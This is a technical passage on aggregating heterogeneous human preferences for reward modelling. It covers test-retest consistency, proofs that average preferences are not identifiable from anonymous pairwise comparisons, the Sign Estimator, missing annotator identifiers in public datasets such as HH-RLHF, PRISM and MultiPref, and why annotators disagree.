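The thought experiment erases people's memories, but real participants may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. A retest then understates inconsistency and overstates persistent disagreement. For example, if 22 per cent of people in the inattentive population repeated a remembered answer, people would disagree with themselves on A against B 37.5 per cent of the time. That is the rate in the opposed population, so the retest results would suggest strong persistent disagreement among people who all have the same tastes.

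Both kidney studies tried to prevent this by mixing the six repeated pairs with dozens of others and changing which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients' details. Changing sides also keeps a habit of clicking the left button from looking like a stable preference. These precautions probably reduce the effect of memory without removing it, especially for a pair that appears up to 20 times in two weeks. As far as memory is concerned, the measured rates of inconsistency are therefore better read as minimums.

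People can also change their minds for good reasons, and this pushes the estimate the other way. A person who thinks about kidney allocation for a week and settles on a new principle counts as inconsistent, although they held a firm view on both occasions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person differed more the further apart the sessions were, which is a sign of gradual change. Independent random errors would have made the models differ by about the same amount whatever the interval. Some participants seemed to consider fewer of the patients' details over time, which could reflect either a clearer view or boredom.

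A short interval between the two questions makes people more likely to remember their first answer, while a long one leaves more time for real changes of mind. Repeating questions both within a session and across sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did, helps separate gradual change from wavering.

People may also read the same question differently the second time. One annotator in PRISM gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model a score of 87 and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration came to mind. They call such judgements constructed preferences, because people form them when asked instead of recalling a settled view. They propose improving the question and treating these answers cautiously, but discarding or giving less weight to answers from people with no view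 at all. A retest shows that a person's answers vary, but not which of these explanations is correct.

Annotators can also consistently interpret a question differently, which shows up in a retest as persistent disagreement. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, so τ would be large even if the two would make the same choices once they agreed on what the word meant. Saravanan and colleagues accept this and define τ as any lasting difference in how people answer, whether it comes from their values or from their understanding of the task. To tell these apart, a researcher could ask annotators what they took the question to mean, or define "helpful" more precisely and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

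## Average preference and strength of preference

A developer who trains one chatbot for everybody may not need to know which preference types exist, because each reply's average score across the population may be enough to decide which replies to encourage. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) treat this average as the natural target when a single chatbot must serve people with different tastes.

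Single pairwise comparisons do not determine the average gap between two items' scores. The probability that one item is chosen over the other is an average of individual people's probabilities of choosing it, and a person's score gap is not proportional to that person's probability. The average probability may not even determine which item has the higher average score.

### Opposite averages from the same 60 per cent

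Here are two populations in which 60 per cent of answers favour A over B.

| Population | Chance of choosing A | Score gap in favour of A | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Strong minority | 70%: 0.857; 30%: 0.001 | 70%: 1.79; 30%: −6.91 | −0.82 |

The average favours A in one population and B in the other. This happens because σ flattens as it approaches 0 and 1, so the exact strength of a very strong preference barely affects the answers but can dominate the average. If the minority's chance of choosing A were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the pair probability would rise by less than 0.003, but the average gap would rise by 0.69.

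The average gap can take any value. If 30 per cent of people choose A with probability 0.999 and the rest choose it with probability 0.429, the pair probability is still 0.60, but the average gap is 1.87 in favour of A.

Limiting the strength of preferences narrows the range of possible average gaps. If nobody's gap exceeds ln 9, so that nobody favours either item by more than 9 to 1, a pair probability of 0.60 implies an average gap between 0.34 and 0.68. The average is lowest when about 20 per cent of people are at the limit in favour of B and the rest choose A with probability 0.73. For the average gap to be negative at 0.60, some people must have gaps larger than about 4 in size, and so choose their favourite more than 98 per cent of the time. Weaker preferences can reverse the sign when the vote is closer. With the ln 9 limit, the sign is uncertain for any pair probability between about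 0.47 and 0.53.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* studies this limited case, with scores between 0 and 1 and a known noise level. With d answers per person, a researcher learns only the averages of the first d powers of q, a person's chance of choosing A. The score gap is the logarithm of q/(1 − q), which is not a polynomial in q, so these averages do not determine the average gap exactly. But polynomials approximate the logarithm well, and the error shrinks exponentially with d. To rank items whose averages differ by at least Δ, a researcher needs a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ), and no method works with fewer.

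### Proofs that the average cannot be learned

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, its term for anything that affects an answer but is unavailable to the reward model, such as who gave the answer. In its model, each person always chooses the item they score higher. Shirali and colleagues summarise its Theorem 3.4 as an impossibility result for two items and two types. To see why it holds, suppose 60 per cent of people score A one point higher and 40 per cent score B one point higher, so the average favours A by 0.2. If the 40 per cent scored B ten points higher instead, the average would favour B by 3.4, but everyone would still give the same answers.

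Without noise, a choice carries no information about strength of preference. Bradley–Terry noise adds some, because people with stronger preferences answer more consistently, but not enough to recover the average scores of a mixture. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in Theorem 2.2 of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for two equally common Bradley–Terry types, even when the researcher knows the pair probabilities exactly. For any estimation method and any error tolerance, there are two types for which the method misses the average scores by more than that tolerance.

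The proof constructs two populations that choose between items a and b.

1. In population 1, everyone scores b higher by ln 2. Everyone therefore chooses a with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.
2. In population 2, half the people score b higher by ln κ, where κ is a large number. They choose a with probability 1/(1 + κ). The other half have a gap of ln((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)) and choose a with probability (2κ − 1)/(3κ + 3).
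3. The pair probability in population 2 is the average of these, ½ × (3 + 2κ − 1)/(3κ + 3) = 1/3. The populations are observationally equivalent, so any method must return the same gap for both.
4. The average gap is 0.69 in population 1. In population 2 it is more than ½(ln κ − ln 2), which grows without limit. It is 3.11 when κ is a thousand and 6.56 when κ is a million.
5. A single returned gap must miss one of the two averages by at least half the distance between them. That distance can be as large as we like, and so can the error.

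In this proof, b leads in both populations, but by different amounts. With two equally common types, the average gap always favours the item that wins most of the answers. If the types choose A with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the average gap favours A exactly when q₁q₂ > (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). This simplifies to q₁ + q₂ > 1, which is also the condition for A to win most of the answers. The majority answer can give the wrong order for two items only when the groups are unequal in size, as in the 70–30 example, or when there are more than two types.

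Shirali and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 states that the ranking of items by average score is not learnable without information about the annotators. Their definition of "learnable" is strict. It requires one algorithm to beat guessing for every possible set of scores, so a single awkward population is enough to make the ranking unlearnable. The number of answers the algorithm needs may depend on the average scores, but not on how scores vary between people.

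One of their three proofs depends on that last condition. In the population where everyone has a gap of 0.41, the pair probability is 0.60. If instead 1 per cent of people have a gap a hundred times as large and the other 99 per cent are indifferent, the average gap is the same, but the pair probability falls to 0.505, and it takes about 400 times as many answers to detect A's lead. Making the group smaller and its gap larger can bring the pair probability as close to 0.5 as we like, so no number of answers fixed in advance is always enough. But a researcher who kept collecting answers would eventually find that A leads. The proof therefore shows that learning the ranking can take arbitrarily many answers, which is weaker than showing that the data do not determine it.

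Another of their proofs does establish the stronger claim. It builds on the construction of Procaccia and colleagues and needs at least four types. Every pair probability is exactly 0.5, yet one item has the highest average score, and it could be any of the items.

The difference between the average of the chances and the chance at the average score depends, to a first approximation, on how much score gaps vary between people. A developer who knew this variance could therefore correct for disagreement during training. Shirali and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.2 that no M-estimator, a method that minimises a sum of one penalty per answer, can learn the variance from anonymous comparisons, because with unlimited data the sum depends on the population only through the pair probabilities. In the two populations at 0.60, the variance is zero when everyone is alike and about 16 with the strong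 minority. Both populations give every dataset the same probability, so no method of any kind can learn the variance from a single pair.

### Why the two-type theorem still holds

These results seem to conflict with the theorem that a full table of pair probabilities almost always determines two Bradley–Terry types, since anyone who knows the types can calculate their average. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the theorem requires enough items. It needs at least five, while their own proof uses two. The theorem also allows a measure-zero set of exceptions, but one exception is enough to prove that no method works for every population.

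The theorem assumes exactly two types, so there is no conflict. There would be one if the theorem allowed any number of types. A population of people with fixed rankings can produce any table that Bradley–Terry types produce, and people with very large score gaps behave almost exactly like people with fixed rankings. Doubling all their gaps would hardly change their answers but would double the average gap. Without a limit on the number of types or the size of the gaps, adding items does not identify the average.

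The average can be identifiable even when the types are not. The opposed and part-indifferent populations have the same average gap between neighbouring items, 0.44, because exactly opposite tastes cancel in the average, as they do in the table.

### Comparing items that are almost the same

A researcher can learn the average preference from single answers if scores depend on measurable features and the items can be very similar. Suppose a person's score is β times a feature such as length. For items that differ by z, the earlier expansion of the pair probability begins ½ + E[β] z/4, so its slope at zero is E[β]/4, whatever the mixture. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line, so averaging people's probabilities gives nearly the same result as applying σ to their average score difference.

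Suppose A has one more unit of the feature than B in the example where A is chosen with probability 0.60. Everyone in the uniform population then has a weight of 0.41 on the feature. In the population with the strong minority, the majority has a weight of 1.79 and the minority has a weight of −6.91. Pairs that differ by less than one unit of the feature distinguish the two populations.

| Difference between the items | Everyone alike | Strong minority |
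|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.506 |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.472 |
| 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.481 |

When the items are close, the majority prefers the one with less of the feature, consistent with the average of −0.82. At a difference of 0.1, the gap between 0.510 and 0.481 reaches twice its standard error with about 1,200 answers.

Measuring the average precisely takes many more answers. At a difference of 0.1, the straight-line formula gives −0.75 instead of −0.82 because the curve bends. A smaller difference reduces this error but makes each answer less informative. With n answers at a difference of z, the estimate of the average β has a standard error of about 2/(z√n), so a standard error of 0.05 takes 160,000 answers at a difference of 0.1 and 640,000 at 0.05. People may also fail to notice very small differences and click at random, in which case the slope at zero is zero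 whatever the average β is.

### How much depends on the noise

The factor of a quarter is the slope of the logistic function when the noise level is 1. If noise levels vary between people, the slope gives the average across people of β divided by noise level. Suppose half the population has a weight β of 1 and a noise level of 0.5, and the other half has a weight of −1.5 and a noise level of 1. The average weight is −0.25, but the estimate from the slope is +0.25. More comparisons would not expose the mistake, because even unlimited answers from one person cannot separate strength of preference from noise.

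Careless answers cause a similar problem. In the inattentive population, everyone has a score gap of 1.10 between neighbouring items, but 60 per cent of answers are random, so the gap estimated from the slope is 0.44. The three worked populations therefore have the same probability for every pair, but their average gaps are 0.44, 0.44 and 1.10.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) avoid the issue in their main analysis by assuming that people's answers contain no noise. Like Gautier and Kitamura, they use only the direction of each person's list of weights, so they set the length of every list to 1. They prove that one answer per person then identifies the average list, provided the researcher can find pairs of items that differ in any chosen direction.

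One can estimate the average weights by recording the direction from the loser's features to the winner's for each answer. If one person answered questions in random directions, the average of these records would, by symmetry, be a fixed multiple of that person's weights (2/π, or about 0.64, with two features). The multiple is the same for everyone, so averaging one record from each of many people gives that multiple of the average weights, even if we don't know who gave which answer.

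This result replaces an assumption about noise with one about strength of preference. It scales every person's list of scores to the same length, so mild preferences count as much as intense ones. In many settings that may be fairer than averaging raw scores, but the two methods can give different averages.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse what happens when developers fit one set of scores to people with different tastes. If the differences between items' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of people's individual weights. Each person counts in that average in proportion to the variance of their answers, so people with the strongest preferences, who nearly always answer the same way, count for almost nothing.

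The Sign Estimator selects the score function that picks the winner in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the predicted margin, whereas standard training takes into account how confident each prediction is.

The method assumes that scores a given amount above an item's average are as common as scores the same amount below it, and that the same holds for gaps between items. Let t be the average gap between two items and ε a person's deviation from it. The pair probability is the average of σ(t + ε), where σ is the logistic function, and it rises with t. When t is zero, it equals exactly ½, because σ(ε) and σ(−ε) sum to 1 and the two deviations are equally common. The majority therefore prefers the item with the higher average score in every pair. The argument works for any rising curve where σ(ε) and σ(−ε) sum to 1, so it depends less on the logistic function than the slope argument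 does.

Under this assumption, the Sign Estimator recovers the ranking by average score, but not the sizes of the gaps between scores. If scores are linear in the features and the feature differences vary continuously around zero, it also recovers the direction of the average weights. Aouad and colleagues prove that the error in this direction shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times as many answers. Normally distributed tastes, which economists often assume, satisfy the symmetry assumption.

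In the 70–30 population, most answers favour A but the average preference favours B, so the Sign Estimator would wrongly rank A first. It would make the same mistake on an example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard training, if that pair were the only one compared. In their example, 70 per cent of people mildly prefer an option and 30 per cent strongly oppose it, and standard training favours the option although the average preference is against it. The Sign Estimator has an advantage only across many pairs, where standard training has to compromise between them.

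Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model summaries of real people's survey answers and asked how likely each person was to prefer one chatbot reply to another, over 43,834 pairs. They then fitted weights to each simulated person and treated the average of these weights as the truth. Standard training produced weights at an angle of 63 degrees to the true average, compared with 41 degrees for the Sign Estimator. Standard training disagreed with the true average on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the Sign Estimator on about 8 per cent. The Sign Estimator also did better than expectation–maximization with two, three or five types, even though that method used information about which answers came from the same person.

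The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption. But an angle of 41 degrees is still large. On average, two simulated people differed by only 10 percentage points in their chance of choosing a reply, which may be less than real people differ. The version of *The Sign Estimator* published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds tests on real feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than standard training and several methods that model separate groups. Because nobody knows the true average in real data, these tests measure how well the method predicts choices, which is related to recovering the average but not the same.

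Without symmetry or a similar assumption, a developer can only limit how far a model falls short of the best achievable average score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this shortfall as the ratio of the best achievable average score to the trained model's average score in the worst case. The best possible guarantee is a ratio of about β/2, where β here measures how sharply choices respond to differences in score. Nash learning from human feedback is a training method that attains this guarantee.

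### Which aims need more than pair probabilities

| Aim | Do exact pair probabilities settle it? |
|---|---|
| Winner of a vote between two items | Yes |
| Ranking by average share of wins (Borda count) | Yes, if the table is complete |
| Ranking by average score | Only with assumptions about noise, symmetry or the number of types |
| Best item for the worst-off type | Not in general |
| A separate chatbot for each type | Not in general |

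A pair probability determines which item would win a vote, but not which item most people usually choose. If 40 per cent of people always choose A and the other 60 per cent choose it a third of the time, A wins 60 per cent of the votes, although most people usually choose B.

The Borda count matters because standard training follows it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores put items in the same order as their average share of wins. This order can depend on which other items people see. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking of the answers, and for 136 it could change the top answer.

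The information needed to choose the best option for the worst-off type cancels out of the table. In the opposed population, choosing A for everyone leaves people with the reverse order 2.20 points below their favourite, while choosing B leaves nobody more than 1.10 points below theirs. In the part-indifferent population, choosing A leaves nobody below their favourite. The table therefore cannot show whether B is the safer choice.

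Helping the worst-off type is difficult even when the types are known. Adding 5 to all of one type's scores changes none of its choices but may change which type appears worst off. Shirali and colleagues use this to prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores, plus a constant, always give a definite ranking. Giving everyone equal weight then leads to the average. Measuring each type's loss relative to its favourite item removes the effect of such shifts, but still assumes that a point means the same for every type.

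### Objections to averaging scores

The case for the average is that it takes strength of preference into account. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90 per cent of people score a reply 0.5 points higher than the alternative, while the other 10 per cent find it offensive and score it 10.5 points lower. The reply would win 56 per cent of the votes, but its average score is 0.6 points lower than the alternative's. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes would remove information that matters a great deal to a minority.

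Critics can reply that the gaps between fitted scores reflect how consistently people choose as well as how strongly they prefer an option, so averaging gives more influence to people who answer consistently. In the 70–30 population, the minority outweighs the majority because its members choose A only once in a thousand times. They may care intensely, or they may be applying a simple rule to a question that hardly matters to them.

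Aouad and colleagues defend the average with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that certain conditions on rational individual and social preferences require society to add up people's utilities. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns preferences between gambles, while their scores describe preferences between definite outcomes. Choices between gambles show how much worse one outcome is than another, relative to a third, but a choice between two replies shows only which one someone prefers, unless strength of preference is inferred from the noise in people's choices.

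A high average can also hide a very unequal result. Ge and colleagues therefore consider subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of people's scores from the average, but one comparison per person cannot identify that standard deviation. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with an example in which three equally common groups score short, medium and long summaries as follows.

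| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Standard training favours medium summaries, and Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. But a medium summary scores 1 for everyone, while a short or long one scores 0 for two of the three groups. People who care about equality could reasonably prefer the medium one even if they knew every score exactly.

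Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also warn against treating a model trained on the average as representing what the population wants.

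## Preference datasets that do not identify annotators

The limits described so far apply to answers that can't be linked to the people who gave them. AI developers seldom collect answers that way. In the best-known public datasets, each annotator made dozens or hundreds of judgements, and the links between one person's judgements disappear when the developer publishes the data or trains a model on them.

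### How the link goes missing

Some people do answer only once. If a website shows a visitor two replies, records a vote and never sees that visitor again, no analysis can recover what a second answer would have shown, because none was collected.

In other cases each person answers many questions, but the publisher leaves out the annotator IDs. Outsiders then cannot tell which comparisons came from the same person, although whoever holds the original records still can.

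Sometimes the published file does contain the annotator code, but the training method ignores it. Standard reward modelling treats all the answers as if they came from one annotator, so it learns the same scores with or without the code. Anyone with the file can fix this by writing software that uses the code.

Researchers often don't distinguish between these situations. Chidambaram and colleagues write that a single pairwise comparison from each of infinitely many users "closely resembles real-world scenarios". Siththaranjan and colleagues call an annotator's identity hidden because developers combine the answers anonymously, but this describes how developers use the data rather than how they collect it.

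### What the public datasets record

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM and their own Community Alignment dataset, built at Meta. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the figures for a fourth dataset, MultiPref, in which ordinary online workers and people with a relevant graduate degree judged the same pairs of replies.

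| Dataset | Answers | Annotators | Answers per person | People judging the same item | Annotator code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | About 1,470 (mean) | 1 | Not released |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | Released |
| MultiPref | 41,844 | 227 | About 184 (mean) | 4 | Released |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 (median) | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | Released |

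The HH-RLHF annotators each gave many answers, enough for a researcher to fit a separate reward model to each annotator if the dataset showed who gave which answer.

OpenAI did link each comparison to the person who made it in a 2020 release of more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries. The sample record in OpenAI's documentation has a "worker" field containing a random-looking string, along with the person's choice, their confidence and notes they made before seeing the original text.

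*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes live conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants scored up to four replies at a time, and a code links each score to the person's survey answers. But participants wrote their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same replies. Researchers can study how one person's choices relate to each other but cannot see two people disagree about the same reply.

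MultiPref has both annotator codes and overlapping labels, but people who use it often set one of them aside. *ResponseRank* keeps one of the four labels for each training pair, chosen at random, to imitate ordinary RLHF data. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the codes to estimate how reliable each annotator is, and finds a reliable majority and a tail of annotators whose answers get less weight. An annotator with unusual but consistent tastes also disagrees with most others, so a method that assumes one shared ranking can mistake minority tastes for carelessness.

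NVIDIA had three to five people judge each reply in HelpSteer2, but published only their combined scores and left out the pairs the annotators disagreed about most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later released the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref in *Diverging Preferences*, with help from the datasets' creators.

Chatbot Arena comes closest to collecting a single comparison from each person. Visitors write their own prompts, so different people almost never judge the same two replies, and some visitors vote once while others return. The leaderboard calculation uses only the names of the two models and the winner, so a hundred votes from one visitor count the same as one vote from each of a hundred visitors.

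Researchers who need several judgements of the same reply have few datasets to choose from. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets each annotator rates a different set of replies, and one of its own four datasets uses reward models in place of human judges. Datasets released in 2026 have helped only a little. PluriHarms, for example, links its ratings to the people who gave them but contains no comparisons of replies. For *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) searched in August for datasets that could be used to compare groups of annotators, and two of the four candidates failed. Jha attributes both failures to discarded identities. HelpSteer2 did discard them, but PRISM kept them and failed only because its annotators did not judge the same replies.

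### What nobody can see without the codes

Suppose people in a dataset choose the longer of two replies half the time overall. If nobody cares about length, a person who answers 19 questions, as the median participant in PRISM did, will usually choose the longer reply between 5 and 14 times. If half the people choose it 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, the counts will bunch around 15 and 4. With annotator codes, a histogram would show this difference. The number of bunches suggests how many types there are, and the size of each bunch shows how common that type is. Without the codes, both populations produce the same figure of 50 per cent, which is compatible with a minority of any size.

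Without annotator codes, a dataset's users also cannot tell whom a trained model serves badly. A reward model that predicts 65 per cent of choices correctly might be right 65 per cent of the time for everybody, or 80 per cent of the time for seven people in ten and 30 per cent for the other three. Checking accuracy person by person is easy with the codes, but for HH-RLHF only someone with the original records could do it.

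Leaving out annotator codes can also make a dataset look more representative than it is. If an analyst treats the 169,352 answers in HH-RLHF as independent, a share near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 0.001. But if the analyst wants to estimate the share of people who like long replies, and each annotator has a fixed view, the data contain only 115 independent views and the standard error is about 0.046. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 115 people at random from the public, there would be a 31 per cent chance that they included nobody from a group making up one per cent of the public.

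### Methods that look for hidden groups

Several methods claim to find disagreement or groups of people in preference data. Where they succeed, they use something more than anonymous single answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one score. In one version, the score of reply A follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance v_A, and the probability of choosing A over B is

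Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(v_A + v_B)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A large variance means that something outside the data, which might be the identity of the annotator, changes how good the reply seems.

The method uses no information about who gave each answer. It infers the variances from how the probabilities for different pairs fit together, assuming that the scores of different replies vary independently. The worked populations share probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.66, which fit the formula exactly if A and C have equal standard deviations and B's is 0.57 times as large. The method could therefore rate A and C as more divisive than B. That is a fair description of the opposed population, but in the inattentive population everyone has the same scores, so no reply is divisive. If a population consists of two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences,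 every probability is 0.5 and the method can't estimate the variances.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not claim to separate these cases, since they count human error as hidden context too. Their main test used HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was the instructions. Some annotators were told to prefer helpful and honest replies, and others to prefer replies that did not go along with harmful requests. The method detected the mixture and showed more uncertainty where the two goals conflicted. Marking down replies with uncertain scores then made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. This does not require knowing who disagrees with whom.

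Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the method on real disagreement between people. They measured how often it rated a sharply contested pair as more contested than an uncontested one, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. About 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs were sharply contested. If the same was true of the 500 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.04, so the score of 0.549 could be chance. Their own version of the method, which learns from all the labels several people gave to the same pair, including ties and preference strength, reached 0.615 and 0.582. Single forced choices do not provide this information.

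MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model for each of several groups of annotators, then trains one chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group gets the least. Chidambaram and colleagues describe its grouping method as hard clustering, which assigns each annotator entirely to the group whose reward model best explains their answers. This can work well when many answers are linked to each annotator.

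With one answer per person, hard clustering can produce two unanimous groups even when no such groups exist. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A, and the algorithm starts with one group that chooses A with probability 0.9 and another that chooses it with probability 0.3. It assigns everyone who chose A to the first group and everyone who chose B to the second. When it re-estimates the groups, the first always chooses A and the second never does. This is the decided population described earlier, and the algorithm would produce it even if every respondent was wavering. A developer who then trained the chatbot to protect the worse-off group might be protecting a group that doesn't exist.

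Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO combines expectation–maximization with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. When each simulated user answered only once, EM-DPO could not separate users with opposite tastes, for the reasons given earlier. A second experiment used polling data on politics, religion and economics from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 simulated users belonged to one country and answered 32 different questions, choosing each answer with the probabilities in that country's poll. For each question, the program drew a second option at random and recorded it as rejected.

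The countries can be recovered because each user's 32 answers are linked. If a typical answer multiplies the odds in favour of the user's true country by only 1.3, then 32 answers multiply them by about 4,400. Shirali and colleagues point out that EM-DPO has no guarantees and that identifying types requires additional assumptions. Here, the links between answers in the data provide the extra information.

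Finding the groups hardly improved the predictions. Averaged over the four countries, a single model trained on everyone matched 73.0 per cent of choices, EM-DPO matched 73.5 per cent, and models trained with the true countries matched 74.0 per cent, so there was little to gain. EM-DPO did produce larger gaps between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers, even compared with the models trained with the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found finer structure within each country, but accuracy did not rise with the gaps, so the models may simply have been more confident.

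The simulated problem is also easier than the real one. Every simulated Mexican's answers are drawn from the same national poll, so two simulated Mexicans differ only by chance, whereas real Mexicans hold different views that persist from one question to the next. The strongest divisions in real data also may not follow national borders.

### Kinds of prompt and kinds of person

Another approach groups the texts by meaning. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm such as K-means then groups the embeddings, and the developer trains one model on each group. Chidambaram and colleagues use a version of this as a baseline.

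If the program embeds only the prompts, the groups are topics such as recipes or programming. A person who wants a brief recipe and a person who wants a detailed one both end up in the recipe group. When developers assign prompts to annotators at random, every topic group contains the same mix of preference types as the whole population, so training a model on one topic leaves the same ambiguity as training it on everything. A model trained only on recipes may still be better at recipes, and a developer could easily mistake that improvement for evidence of different preference types.

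If the program also embeds the chosen replies, it may put people who chose detailed recipes in one group and people who chose brief ones in another. With one answer per person, this is hard clustering again, so someone who prefers detail slightly more often than not goes into the group that matches their single choice.

In PRISM, a prompt's topic is only a weak clue to who wrote it, even though people chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics, leaving out the 30 per cent that fitted none. They found some statistically significant links between people's backgrounds and their topics, but every topic included prompts from a wide variety of people. Even a strong link would not show what a person wants from a reply.

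### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs diverged, and in 11 per cent each reply was strongly preferred by at least one annotator. The figures for HelpSteer2 were 24 and 15 per cent.

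They developed ten categories of cause by reading 100 diverging examples from each dataset. Three of them then independently classified 50 new examples from each, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
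| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes, not mistakes by annotators. The results make that plausible, but reading the replies tests it only indirectly. Two replies can differ in length without that being the reason people disagreed, and the table gives no matching figures for pairs on which everyone agreed. It also doesn't show that the same people always prefer brevity. MultiPref's annotator codes could be used to check directly whether someone who chose the shorter reply in one pair tends to do so in others.

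Jha used MultiPref to test whether the choice of annotators matters. The two experts judging a pair gave it different labels half the time. In the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed and the two ordinary workers agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that experts have different tastes from other people, because two agreeing people would contradict another two just as often if 82 per cent of everyone preferred the same reply in each pair. But the labels for individual pairs clearly depend on who gave them. The ranking of the six AI models in the data was the same with either group's labels, but Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would change with a probability of 0.86.

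Evaluation can also hide disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked a language model, a common substitute for human judges, to judge the same pairs. It named a winner in 73.1 per cent of the MultiPref pairs where people agreed and in 73.8 per cent of those where they disagreed.

Annotators can show different preferences only where the replies differ, and the replies may all be alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies, including one from each end of a scale of values, such as religious and secular. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a model's set of four replies included none that expressed traditional values, or none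 that stressed economic and physical security.

When a set of replies has no traditional option, an annotator who wants one cannot choose it, and their answers would look like everybody else's even with an annotator ID attached. Asking one model to write four replies expressing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15 to 60 per cent. The Community Alignment dataset uses this method.

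### Reasons to leave identifiers out

Privacy is the strongest reason for developers not to publish annotator codes. Although a single choice between two replies reveals almost nothing about a person, hundreds of linked choices can reveal their politics, religion and worries. The links that help researchers find preference types can also help a stranger recognise an individual. Liu and colleagues list raw feedback, user interactions and information about annotators among the sensitive data that RLHF relies on, and note that technical privacy protections can noticeably increase estimation error.

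PRISM links conversations to annotator profiles, and releasing it took many precautions. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and informed consent, replaced identities with codes, let people decline to answer any demographic question and asked them not to give names or addresses. Some risk remains because the profiles include age, religion, ethnicity and country of birth, and the study invited people to discuss controversial subjects. If a participant came from a small country, a colleague who knew they had taken part might be able to find their conversations. Commercial annotators may never have agreed to a release like this.

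Leaving out annotator codes also makes a dataset simpler. A record with only a prompt, two replies and a choice works with almost any training software and needs no rules about who may see personal details.

Cost is a weaker argument, at least against annotator codes, because companies that pay annotators already have to track who did what. Asking several people to judge the same pair does cost money. MultiPref's 41,844 answers cover 10,461 pairs, and the same number of answers could have covered four times as many pairs once each. If everyone had the same tastes, the wider coverage would usually be a better use of the money. Recruiting a varied group is expensive too. PRISM paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, which comes to roughly £15,750 for 1,500 people before any other costs, and Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour.

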